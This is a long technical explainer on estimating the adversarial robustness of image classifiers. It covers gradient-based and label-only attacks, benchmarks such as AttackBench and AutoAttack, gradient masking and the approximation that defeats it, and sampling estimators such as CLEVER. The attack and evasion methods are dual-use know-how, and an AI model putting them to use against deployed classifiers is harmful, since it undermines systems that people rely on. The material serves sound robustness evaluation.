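Attacks solve one of two problems. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, while a fixed-budget attack looks for the most damaging change of size at most $\epsilon$. The fixed-budget problem is easier, as Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. If a step makes the change too large, the attack can shrink it back to size $\epsilon$. A minimum-norm attack has no equally simple way to move an input to the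 nearest mistake, because it is still searching for that mistake.

### DeepFool step by step

Most attacks use the gradient of the classifier's score. This is a vector that points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, uses the gradient to treat the classifier as if it were linear. With two classes and a score $f$ whose sign decides the class, it works like this:

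1. Compute the score and its gradient at the current point $x_i$.
2. Move to the nearest point where the score would be zero if it were linear with that gradient:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i)$$

3. Repeat until the class changes.
4. Multiply the total change by 1.02, so that it ends slightly past the boundary.

If the classifier is linear, the first move reaches the boundary exactly. A simple curved example is $f(x) = x^2 - 1$, which is positive outside the interval from −1 to 1 and negative inside it. An attacker who starts at $x = 3$ has to reach 1, so the true distance is 2. The slope at $x$ is $2x$.

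| Moves made | $x$ | Score | Slope | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 6 | −1.333 |
| 1 | 1.667 | 1.778 | 3.333 | −0.533 |
| 2 | 1.133 | 0.284 | 2.267 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 1.008 | 0.016 | 2.016 | −0.008 |

This is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The curve bends upwards, so it lies above each of its tangent lines, and the point where a tangent reaches zero is always slightly short of the boundary. Each move therefore brings the input closer to 1 without passing it, and the class never changes. If a program stopped at 1.008 and reported a change of 1.992, that figure would be below the true distance of 2, so it would not be an upper bound.

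The overshoot fixes this by multiplying the total change by 1.02. The total after three moves is 1.992, so the overshoot increases it to 2.032. This puts the input at 0.968, where the score is −0.063 and the class has changed. The measured distance is then 1.6% too large.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the top class's lead over that rival by how fast a change to the input can reduce the lead. Suppose the top class leads class B by 2 and class C by 1, and a change of size 1 can reduce the lead over B by 4 but the lead over C by only 1. The estimated distances are then 0.5 and 1, so DeepFool moves the input towards B even though C has the second-highest score.

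Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest change. For example, on the same curve, the point $x = 0.1$ is 0.9 away from the boundary at 1. But the slope there is only 0.2 and the score is −0.99, so the first move has length 0.99/0.2 = 4.95 and ends at 5.05. The class has changed, so DeepFool stops and reports more than five times the true distance.

### The first figures for large networks

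Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with two earlier attacks. For each attack, they divided the $\ell_2$ norm of each change by the $\ell_2$ norm of its input, then averaged these ratios. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, changing every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the training loss. The other attack, by Szegedy and colleagues, solves a series of optimisation problems for each image.

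| Network and dataset | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not reported |

GoogLeNet appeared about 25 times as robust when measured with the fast gradient sign method as it did with DeepFool. This is partly because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave the fast gradient sign method a single step size for all inputs, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so inputs that were easy to fool received much larger changes than they needed. DeepFool chose a size for each input. It took 0.8 seconds per ImageNet image on 2015 hardware.

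A weak attack can also lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a defence works. In another experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained Network in Network on images altered by the fast gradient sign method. The benefit looked larger when measured with that same method than with DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method also did not detect that robustness had fallen after the first pass through the training data.

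### Carlini and Wagner's trade-off

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the size of the change and the goal of causing a mistake into one sum:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta)$$

Here $g$ is positive until the attack succeeds and zero from then on. When any wrong class counts as success, $g$ is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, or zero if that difference is negative. The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to causing a mistake relative to keeping the change small.

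If the curve is $x^2 - 1$ and the attack starts at $x = 3$, the sum is $(x-3)^2 + c(x^2-1)$ until the attack reaches the boundary at $x = 1$, and its minimum is at $x = 3/(1+c)$. With $c = 1$ the minimum is at 1.5, which is still on the original side. It reaches the boundary only when $c = 2$. An attack starting at $x = 9$ would need $c = 8$, so the right value of $c$ depends on the input.

On this curve, a larger $c$ would do no harm, because the minimum stays at the boundary. On a network, a large $c$ makes the first steps go wherever $g$ falls fastest, whatever the size of the change, so the search can end at a misclassified input far from $x$. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but it found larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works, trying 20 values with 10,000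 gradient steps each. The size of the resulting change was within 5% of that from the best $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. These percentages compare different values of $c$ and don't show how close the attack came to $r(x)$.

Carlini and Wagner also tested seven versions of $g$, and the worst produced changes about three times as large as the best. The best versions used logits, the class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which earlier attacks had relied on. Near the original image, a confident network's probabilities hardly respond to small changes. The average gradient of the cross-entropy loss was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest misclassified image, so a $c$ large enough to start the search was far too large by the end.

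Carlini and Wagner also had to keep the altered images valid. They express each pixel using a tanh function whose output always stays within the allowed range, instead of clipping values that fall outside it. Image files store brightness as whole numbers, and rounding to those numbers can undo a very small change. Carlini and Wagner therefore round their results before counting successes, and adjust individual pixels if rounding has made the attack worse.

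The experiments target a chosen wrong class, so one attack on one network gives several averages, depending on how that class is chosen. On MNIST, the mean $\ell_2$ change was 1.94 for the easiest wrong class, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. Only the first average corresponds to $r(x)$, because $r(x)$ allows any wrong class.

### Minimum-norm attacks without a trade-off constant

Rony and colleagues found that the best $c$ for MNIST images ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, and that it tended to be higher for adversarially trained networks. Their own attack, DDN, has no such constant. It keeps a current size $\epsilon$ for the change and repeats three operations:

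- Take a step of fixed length along the gradient of the loss.
- Multiply $\epsilon$ by $1-\gamma$ if the previous point was already a mistake, or by $1+\gamma$ if it wasn't.
- Rescale the change to have size $\epsilon$, and clip pixels to the valid range.

The attack returns the smallest successful change it found. On the curve from $x = 3$, with $\gamma = 0.05$ and a starting size of 1, the size grows until it passes 2, at about 2.08, and the attack then alternates between success and failure. Each pair of steps multiplies the size by $1-\gamma^2$, or 0.9975, so the successful sizes decrease towards 2. Rony and colleagues report that DDN attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in under 10 minutes, compared with over 35 hours for Carlini and Wagner's attack, and found smaller changes.

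FMN extends this approach to the $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. According to *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), FMN keeps the best change found so far, shrinks the allowed size towards the size of that change after a success, and expands the allowed size after a failure. FAB, by Croce and Hein, is closer to DeepFool. It also moves to the linearised boundary, but pulls each new point back towards the original input, which helps it avoid stopping at a distant part of the boundary.

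### Attacks that use only the label

Decision-based attacks need only the predicted class, not gradients or scores. HopSkipJump, a common one, starts from an input that the classifier already gets wrong, such as heavy noise, and uses binary search between that input and the original to find a misclassified point close to the boundary. It then tries small random changes around that point. From the resulting labels, it estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary and uses this to look for a misclassified point closer to the original.

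On the curve, an attacker at $x = 0$ who knows that $x = 3$ has the other label can test 1.5, 0.75, 1.125, 0.9375 and 1.031. The smallest successful change in these five queries is 1.031, compared with a true distance of 1. In an image with thousands of coordinates, finding a good direction takes many more queries.

Siedel and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with a gradient attack on 20 CIFAR-10 images, using the $\ell_\infty$ norm. HopSkipJump found smaller changes for some images but did worse on average, and each step took longer. It is still useful as a second attack because keeping the smaller of two successful changes for each image can tighten the upper bound but never loosen it.

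### Fixed-budget attacks and the search over epsilon

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard fixed-budget attack. It repeatedly changes the input to increase the classifier's loss, and whenever the total change exceeds $\epsilon$, it moves the input back to the nearest point within that limit. For each input, the attack either succeeds or fails at that $\epsilon$, and the attacked accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly.

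AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences, which doesn't change if the network multiplies all its logits by a constant. The third attack is FAB, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches and uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if it survives all four. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one $\epsilon$ for each norm, such as 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ changes to CIFAR-10 images.

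The average size of the changes that PGD finds is a poor estimate of $r(x)$, because nothing in PGD keeps a change smaller than the budget. Distances can instead be estimated by running PGD repeatedly in a binary search over $\epsilon$. On the curve from $x = 3$, an attack with $\epsilon = 3$ succeeds, 1.5 fails, 2.25 succeeds, 1.875 fails and 2.0625 succeeds. The smallest successful value, 2.0625, is an upper bound on the true distance, which is 2. But if PGD fails on a network at $\epsilon = 1.875$ because it missed a misclassified input within that distance, the binary search moves on to larger values and the final estimate is too large.

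*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) used a search of this kind to compare fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks, and found that APGD did as well as the best minimum-norm attacks under several norms. Converting in the other direction needs no further attacks. Once a minimum-norm attack has found a distance for every input, the attacked accuracy at any $\epsilon$ is the share of inputs whose distance is greater than $\epsilon$.

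### What corrupts an average

Leaving out inputs on which the attack failed makes the mean distance misleading. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of objectives for the hardest wrong class on MNIST, one objective had a mean change of 2.93 but succeeded on only 18% of the inputs, while another had a mean change of 6.03 and succeeded on all of them. Their table averages only the successes, which for a weak attack are mostly the inputs closest to the boundary, so the lower mean doesn't show that the first attack is better.

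In their plots, Siedel and colleagues give each input on which the attack failed the largest distance found for any other input. This keeps the input in the sample, but the value is not an upper bound, since the input's true distance to misclassification may be larger. A safer substitute is the distance to the nearest image that the classifier assigns to a class other than the input's true label. This distance is always an upper bound, although usually a very loose one, because changing the input into that image would cause a misclassification. Reporting the median also works if fewer than half the attacks fail, because failures can then be counted as large values without knowing their exact distances.

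Failures of this kind happen when an attack takes too few steps, and they are most likely on robust networks. Siedel and colleagues used 500 steps of length 0.005 for $\ell_2$ distances on two ordinary networks, so no change could exceed 2.5. This was not enough for an adversarially trained network, so they raised the limit to 10,000 steps. Steps that are too long make the measured distances too large. The attack stops at the first step that changes the class, so its distances cluster at multiples of the step length and overstate the true values by up to one step. For $\ell_\infty$ distances, the team chose a step of 0.0003, about a thirteenth of one brightness level in an image file.

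Average distances under different norms are not comparable. For a single network, Siedel and colleagues measured mean distances of 3.66 in $\ell_1$, 0.146 in $\ell_2$ and 0.0052 in $\ell_\infty$. Rankings also change with the norm. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks by the area under their curves of accuracy under attack. The most robust network under $\ell_\infty$, which had been trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes, ranked sixteenth under $\ell_2$.

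### Gradient masking

A gradient-based attack can fail to find a nearby mistake when the gradient is useless. For example, the curve $x^2 - 1$ has zero slope at $x = 0$. There is a boundary one unit away on each side, but the gradient gives no direction, and DeepFool would have to divide by zero. A decision-based attack still works there, as the five queries above show.

A defence can make the score flat almost everywhere without moving the boundary. Suppose the classifier rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 0.4 before computing the score. Inputs just below 1 round to 0.8 and get a negative score, while inputs just above 1 round to 1.2 and get a positive one. The boundary is still at 1, so every distance is unchanged. But the score now has zero slope everywhere except at the jumps. A gradient attack that starts at $x = 2$ never moves, so the rounding would appear to have made the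 classifier robust if attacked accuracy were measured with this attack.

Rony and colleagues describe the usual way around this, backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack runs the real classifier to get its predictions but uses an approximate gradient. Here, it can ignore the rounding and take the slope to be twice the rounded input. DeepFool then moves from $x = 2$ to 1.25, 1.067 and 0.883, where the class has changed. The resulting bound is 1.117, close to the true distance of 1.

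Defences can also mask gradients by adding randomness, which makes each gradient an unreliable guide to the next step. Even an ordinary network can mask gradients by being very confident, as Carlini and Wagner's cross-entropy result shows. One warning sign of masking is that an attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change. Such an attack could replace the image with one from another class, so any failure comes from the search. Another is that a decision-based attack finds smaller changes than a gradient attack, even though it has less information to work with.

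### "Empirical robustness" in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an open-source Python library of attacks, defences and robustness scores. Its "empirical robustness" score is meant to estimate the average adversarial distance. The function that computes it runs a chosen attack in a mode intended to stop at the smallest successful change. In ART's 1.x source code, the function then discards every input whose predicted class did not change, divides the size of each remaining change by the size of its input, and averages the results. If the attack fails on every input, the function returns 0.

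A stronger attack can raise the score, because the score averages only the changes that succeed. Suppose a weak attack succeeds on two inputs out of ten, with relative changes of 0.01, for a score of 0.01. If a stronger attack finds the same two changes and also succeeds on the other eight inputs with relative changes of 0.05, the score rises to 0.042. A returned value of 0 looks like extreme fragility but can mean that the attack never worked. Anyone using the score should report the attack's success rate with it.

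Siedel and colleagues found that the function worked only with an iterated fast gradient sign attack, and that other attacks found clearly smaller changes. ART's versions of PGD and AutoAttack were unsuitable for measuring distances because they continue to the full $\epsilon$ after the class has changed. Siedel and colleagues therefore ran PGD one step at a time and checked the class after each step. They also ran a second attack for each norm and kept the smaller distance. For $\ell_2$ they chose Carlini and Wagner's attack, which usually found the smallest changes but took about 40 times as long as PGD.

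### How far attacks fall short of the best known distance

Papers that introduce new attacks usually report that they beat older ones, but the comparisons use different networks, software and amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to test attacks under the same conditions. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, from six libraries and the attacks' original code. The CIFAR-10 tests used the full test set and five networks, and the ImageNet tests used 5,000 images and four networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting predictions and gradient computations separately. AttackBench also recorded the smallest successful change an attack found, even if the attack returned a later, larger one.

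For each image, the reference is the smallest change found by any attack. An attack's optimality compares its attacked-accuracy curve with the curve for these best distances:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - \text{area under the attack's curve}}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - \text{area under the best curve}}$$

Here $\rho$ is accuracy on unaltered images, $\epsilon_0$ is the perturbation size at which the best curve reaches zero, and both areas are measured up to $\epsilon_0$. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best known distance on every image, and 0% means it found no mistake within $\epsilon_0$.

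An attack can have high optimality even when its mean distance is far too large. Classifier A from the previous section has best distances of 0.01 on five inputs and 0.20 on the other five. An attack that doubled every distance would give a mean of 0.21 instead of 0.105. But the areas stop at $\epsilon_0 = 0.20$, so they leave out the error on the five harder inputs. With distances capped at 0.20, the attack's mean is 0.11, and its optimality is (0.20 − 0.11)/(0.20 − 0.105), or about 95%. If the best distances were spread evenly between 0 and $\epsilon_0$, doubling them would give an optimality of 50%.

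For $\ell_2$ changes on CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD shared the highest average optimality, 92.9%. For $\ell_\infty$, a version of APGD that tries several target classes had the highest, 97.6%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, since different attacks were best on different images. DeepFool was among the worst for $\ell_2$, with 40.6% in the Foolbox library and 32.3% in ART. Four of the five networks used types of defence that hardly existed when DeepFool appeared, so these scores don't show that its early figures for undefended networks were equally inaccurate.

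The choice of software could matter more than the choice of attack. For $\ell_1$ changes on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while ART's version scored about 26%. ART's version restarts the attack five times by default instead of once, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller values of $\epsilon$. On ImageNet, APGD scored 95.9% for $\ell_2$ in the AdvLib library and 36.2% in the original code. AdvLib's default loss is the ratio of logit differences, while the original code used cross-entropy. This difference is a likely cause of the gap, given Carlini and Wagner's results, but Cinà and colleagues don't report a test that changes the loss alone. AttackBench therefore partly measures default settings, which are also what most users run.

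Nearly all the best attacks rescale the gradient so that its length doesn't determine the step size, and none of the top-ranked ones keeps the step size fixed. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors that made some implementations crash, including Foolbox's version of FMN for $\ell_0$.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

Because no single attack is best on every image, Scionis and colleagues combined seven minimum-norm attacks. One was APGD, which they converted into a minimum-norm attack by adding a rule like FMN's for adjusting the perturbation size, so it no longer has to be rerun at many values of $\epsilon$. They set the number of passes for each attack with a greedy procedure, which repeatedly adds the passes that improve optimality most relative to the computation they require. They chose these allocations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images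 per network.

With 12,000 passes per image, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 test networks for $\ell_1$, 12 for $\ell_2$ and 10 for $\ell_\infty$. The comparison somewhat favours the combination, because the best known distances come from the same pool of attacks. Scionis and colleagues also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve with straight lines between ten values of $\epsilon$. Where the true curve bends upwards, those lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker.

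Attacked accuracy at RobustBench's usual $\epsilon$ avoids both problems. For $\ell_2$, the combination never gave higher accuracy than AutoAttack on any of the 13 networks, and its accuracy was lower by an average of 1.5 percentage points. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the combination left 15.5%, so AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy was at least 4.8 points too high. For $\ell_\infty$, AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the combination by an average of 0.2 points. AutoAttack therefore seems close to the best available attack for $\ell_\infty$, but less reliable for $\ell_2$.

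The choice of $\epsilon$ made a larger difference to rankings. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at ten $\ell_2$ sizes, 17 of them moved by at least five places. To avoid choosing an $\epsilon$, they propose the Defense Optimality Index. It divides the area under a network's curve by the area for an imaginary network that has, on each image, the largest attacked distance of any network in the comparison. By the area identity, the index equals the network's mean attacked distance divided by the imaginary network's mean. Within one comparison, it ranks networks exactly as the mean does, but adding a network can change its value. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the method doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients.

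Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save computation. Suppose a developer has tested network A with 12,000 passes per image and a new network B with 4,000. More passes can only lower B's curve, so if it already lies below A's, they conclude that B is less robust and that testing can stop. This holds for comparisons under their pool of attacks, but it doesn't establish which network is truly more robust, because A's curve is also only an upper bound and an attack outside the pool might lower it below B's.

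## What sampling studies measure

A third approach, besides attacks and proofs, is to evaluate a classifier at many random points near an input. Some studies use the results to estimate the adversarial distance, and others use them to estimate the share of nearby inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

### CLEVER: a distance estimated from sampled gradients

CLEVER belongs to the first group. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, derived it from a theorem that does give a certificate. Suppose a classifier predicts class $c$ for an input $x$, and let $g_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$ be its margin over a rival class $j$. The prediction can switch to $j$ only if this margin falls to zero. If the margin changes by at most $L_j$ per unit of distance everywhere within distance $R$ of $x$, then the prediction stays the same for every change smaller than

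$$\min\left\{\min_{j \neq c} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j},\; R\right\}$$

Here $L_j$ is the local Lipschitz constant of the margin, which equals the largest gradient norm inside the ball of radius $R$. (For $\ell_2$ changes this is the gradient's $\ell_2$ norm, and for $\ell_\infty$ changes its $\ell_1$ norm.)

On the curve $x^2 - 1$ from the previous section, an input at $x = 3$ has a margin of 8 and a true distance of 2. With $R = 1$, the steepest slope between 2 and 4 is 8, so the theorem gives 8/8 = 1. With $R = 5$, the ball reaches $x = 8$, where the slope is 16, and the bound drops to 0.5. Both bounds are valid, but a larger ball usually contains steeper slopes, which weakens the bound.

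The difficulty is finding $L_j$ for a deep network. Weng and colleagues estimate it like this:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball around $x$ and compute the gradient norm of the margin at each one.
2. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 norms.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and use its upper endpoint as the estimate of $L_j$.

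The reverse Weibull comes from extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution must belong to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit:

$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\} \quad \text{for } y < a$$

The fit chooses $a$, $b$ and $c$ to match the 500 maxima. The estimated endpoint is $a$, so the estimate of $L_j$ can exceed every gradient norm in the sample. If the estimate is still too low, the score is too high and may no longer be a lower bound on the distance.

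Weng and colleagues argue that the reverse Weibull is the right family because gradient norms in the ball are bounded. But the maxima of a bounded quantity can also follow the Gumbel family if values near the limit are rare enough. The reverse Weibull passed a goodness-of-fit test for nearly all their images. That test uses only the sampled maxima, so it can't rule out a small, steep region that no sample reached.

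Random sampling can easily miss such a region. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. The share within 99% of the radius is $0.99^{3072}$, less than one part in a trillion. Weng and colleagues used $R = 5$, so uniform random points are almost exactly 5 away from the image. The nearest misclassified inputs are much closer, so CLEVER estimates the steepest slope between the image and those inputs from slopes measured much farther away, in random directions.

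### How CLEVER compares with attack distances

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with Carlini and Wagner's attack on small networks with and without two early defences. Defensive distillation trains a network on the class probabilities predicted by an earlier one, and bounded ReLU caps each unit's output. The figures are mean $\ell_2$ distances over 100 test images, and the attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class.

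| Network | Carlini and Wagner's attack | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.500 | 0.721 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.548 | 0.865 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, defensive distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 |

Each mean score is below the attack's mean distance, as it should be for a lower bound. The CIFAR-10 networks rank in the same order on both measures. On MNIST, however, the bounded ReLU network appears more robust than the undefended one by CLEVER score, although the attack found smaller changes that fool the bounded network.

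The results were worse when the attack had to reach a particular wrong class. For the least likely class on the bounded ReLU MNIST network, the mean CLEVER score was 3.312, but the attack succeeded on every image with a mean change of 2.349. For the most likely wrong class on a small CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the mean score was 0.599 and the mean change was 0.262. CLEVER must therefore have exceeded the true distance on at least some of these images.

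Weng and colleagues also checked individual images on three ImageNet networks. For $\ell_2$ changes, the CLEVER score exceeded the attack's distance on at most 4% of images for MobileNet and ResNet-50. For Inception-v3 it did so on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, though they note that the excess was usually small. For $\ell_\infty$ changes, no score exceeded the attack's distance, and the mean scores were several times smaller than the attack distances. These percentages are minimum failure rates, because a score can be below the attack's distance and still be above the true distance.

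A later version of the score also uses curvature. It measures the gradient only at $x$ and estimates how fast the gradient can change by sampling the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. With a margin of 8, a slope of 6 and a second derivative of 2, the curve at $x = 3$ gets a bound of $(-6 + \sqrt{36 + 32})/2$, about 1.12, slightly better than the 1 from the original formula. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports similar averages for the two versions on a CIFAR-10 network. For the least likely class, the averages were 0.057 for the original and 0.051 for the new version, compared with an attack distance of 0.310.

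### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) argued that CLEVER shares the main weakness of gradient attacks. His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a fragile network, so the network receives a rounded version of each input. Random points almost never land on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER therefore estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero and returns the largest score it can, $R$.

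For the earlier classifier that rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 0.4, the input $x = 2$ has a distance of 1. With $R = 5$, CLEVER would give that input a score of 5.

A staircase is not Lipschitz continuous, so the theorem behind CLEVER doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a small fraction $\delta$ of each step. The theorem applies to this modified function, and the exact Lipschitz constant would give a valid bound, though a tiny one because the ramps are so steep. CLEVER fails because its samples can miss the ramps. Its 512,000 samples of a CIFAR-10 image contain about 1.6 billion coordinates, and if $\delta$ is $10^{-11}$, the chance that even one of them lands on a ramp is under 2%.

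Goodfellow also points out that computers round every number, so any function they evaluate is constant or changes in jumps. In a network with sigmoid units, some units can saturate until their gradients round to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user can't tell whether a high score means that the network is robust or that the estimate failed.

Weng and colleagues reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they designed CLEVER for developers who know how their network processes its input. Such a developer can handle a staircase as an attacker would, by ignoring the rounding when computing gradients (backward pass differentiable approximation). They add that CLEVER avoids saturation in the final probabilities by using logits, and that its random samples are likely to fall outside a small region of masked gradients around the input.

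The test used a DenseNet-121 network and 100 ImageNet images, excluding any the network misclassified. One defence reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. For the most likely wrong class, the mean score was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with JPEG. Neither defence inflated the score, so the approximation solved the problem for masking that the developer knows about.

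The reply doesn't solve the problem of unnoticed masking, because using logits avoids saturation at the output but not in units deeper inside the network. Goodfellow's more general point, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", also holds. The Inception-v3 results support it without any deliberate masking, since CLEVER's estimated lower bound exceeded the size of a successful attack's perturbation on up to a quarter of the images. CLEVER is also harder to check than an attack, which produces a misclassified input that anyone can verify.

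### How much of a neighbourhood is misclassified

Other sampling methods measure how often random changes to an input, drawn from a chosen distribution, alter the prediction. They don't search for the nearest misclassified input.

Simple counting works if mistakes are common. If one change in a billion causes a mistake, it takes billions of samples to estimate that rate. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use adaptive multi-level splitting instead, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

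1. Draw many random changes, and for each one compute the highest rival score minus the predicted class's score. A value of zero or more is a mistake.
2. Find the level that the top tenth of the changes reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the remaining changes until there are as many as before, then move each copy by a random walk that never drops below that level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, and multiply together the shares kept in each round.

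If three rounds each keep a tenth of the changes and 40% of the next set cause mistakes, the estimated probability of a mistake is $0.1^3 \times 0.4 = 0.0004$. Without a cutoff, the process would never end when there are no mistakes to find, so it stops and returns zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network had counterexamples and the other 328 had none. Splitting found counterexamples for all 172 and none for the other 328. Simple counting with 10 billion samples missed eight of the rarest. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for counting. Splitting also agreed with simple counting on a CIFAR-100 network with about 2 million parameters, where mistakes were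 common enough for counting to work.

A positive estimate comes with at least one mistake, which gives an upper bound on $r(x)$, but an estimate of zero gives no lower bound. In one MNIST experiment the minimum was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, and even a wide region of mistakes can fall below it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a cube of mistakes 72% as wide as the $\ell_\infty$ ball would fill only $0.72^{784}$ of the ball, which is less than this minimum. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are when there is an effective adversary.

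### PROVERO's confidence guarantee

Splitting gives an estimate with no stated chance of being wrong. PROVERO, a tool by Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, answers a simpler question and adds a guarantee. It tests whether the adversarial density, the share of inputs in a ball around $x$ that the network misclassifies, is below a threshold $\theta$. The user also chooses a tolerance $\eta$ and an error probability $\delta$:

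- If the density is at most $\theta$, the algorithm answers "yes" with probability at least $1 - \delta$.
- If the density is above $\theta + \eta$, it answers "no" with probability at least $1 - \delta$.
- If the density is in between, either answer is acceptable.

A "yes" is therefore evidence that the density is at most $\theta + \eta$. This holds for any network, because the test needs only independent samples and the network's outputs.

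Estimating the density directly with the standard formula requires about 55 million samples for $\theta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$. PROVERO uses fewer samples by testing easier claims first. If the true density is 0.3, it can establish that the density is well above 0.1 without measuring it to within 0.001, and needs only 4,246 samples. The number of samples approaches that of direct estimation only when the density is very close to the threshold.

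Baluta and colleagues define adversarial hardness as the largest ball size at which PROVERO returns "yes" for $\theta = 0.001$. They compared it with the perturbation sizes of successful attacks, using 25 images for each of 38 MNIST and ImageNet networks. The average correlation was 0.86 for PGD and 0.84 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but the correlations for Inception-v3 were only 0.58 and 0.49.

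They suggest using hardness to compare two networks, but these correlations only show that, on the same network, images that tolerate more random noise also tend to need larger attacks. Two networks could both have a high correlation and still differ in how much smaller the attacks are than the random noise they tolerate, in which case hardness might rank them wrongly.

### Average-case robustness

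Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, measure the probability that a prediction stays the same under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. For a linear classifier with two classes, this probability has an exact formula:

$$P(\text{same prediction}) = \Phi\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. With more classes, some noise crosses several boundaries at once, so adding the separate probabilities would count it more than once. The formula then needs a multivariate normal distribution that accounts for the angles between the boundaries.

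For deep networks, Han and colleagues use a linear approximation of the network and apply the same formula. Their simplest estimator uses the gradient at the input. A more accurate one averages the network's scores and gradients over a few noisy copies of the input. For 50 CIFAR-10 images on a graphics processor, the first took 2 seconds and the second took 6, while counting with 10,000 samples per image took about 20 minutes. The approximations become less accurate as the noise grows, because the network is less linear over a larger region.

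The measure is recommended for understanding and debugging models rather than for security. For example, one CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise much better on frogs than on airplanes. Images with low scores tended to show objects similar in colour to their backgrounds.

### Why random noise is a poor guide to the adversarial distance

For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues' factor of $\sqrt{d}$ between random and adversarial changes follows from geometry. Only the part of a change that is perpendicular to the boundary brings an input closer to it. If a random change has length $t$ in $d$ dimensions, that part typically has length $t/\sqrt{d}$, so the noise needs a length of about $r\sqrt{d}$ to reach a boundary at distance $r$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 dimensions, so random noise typically has to be about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times longer than the smallest adversarial change.

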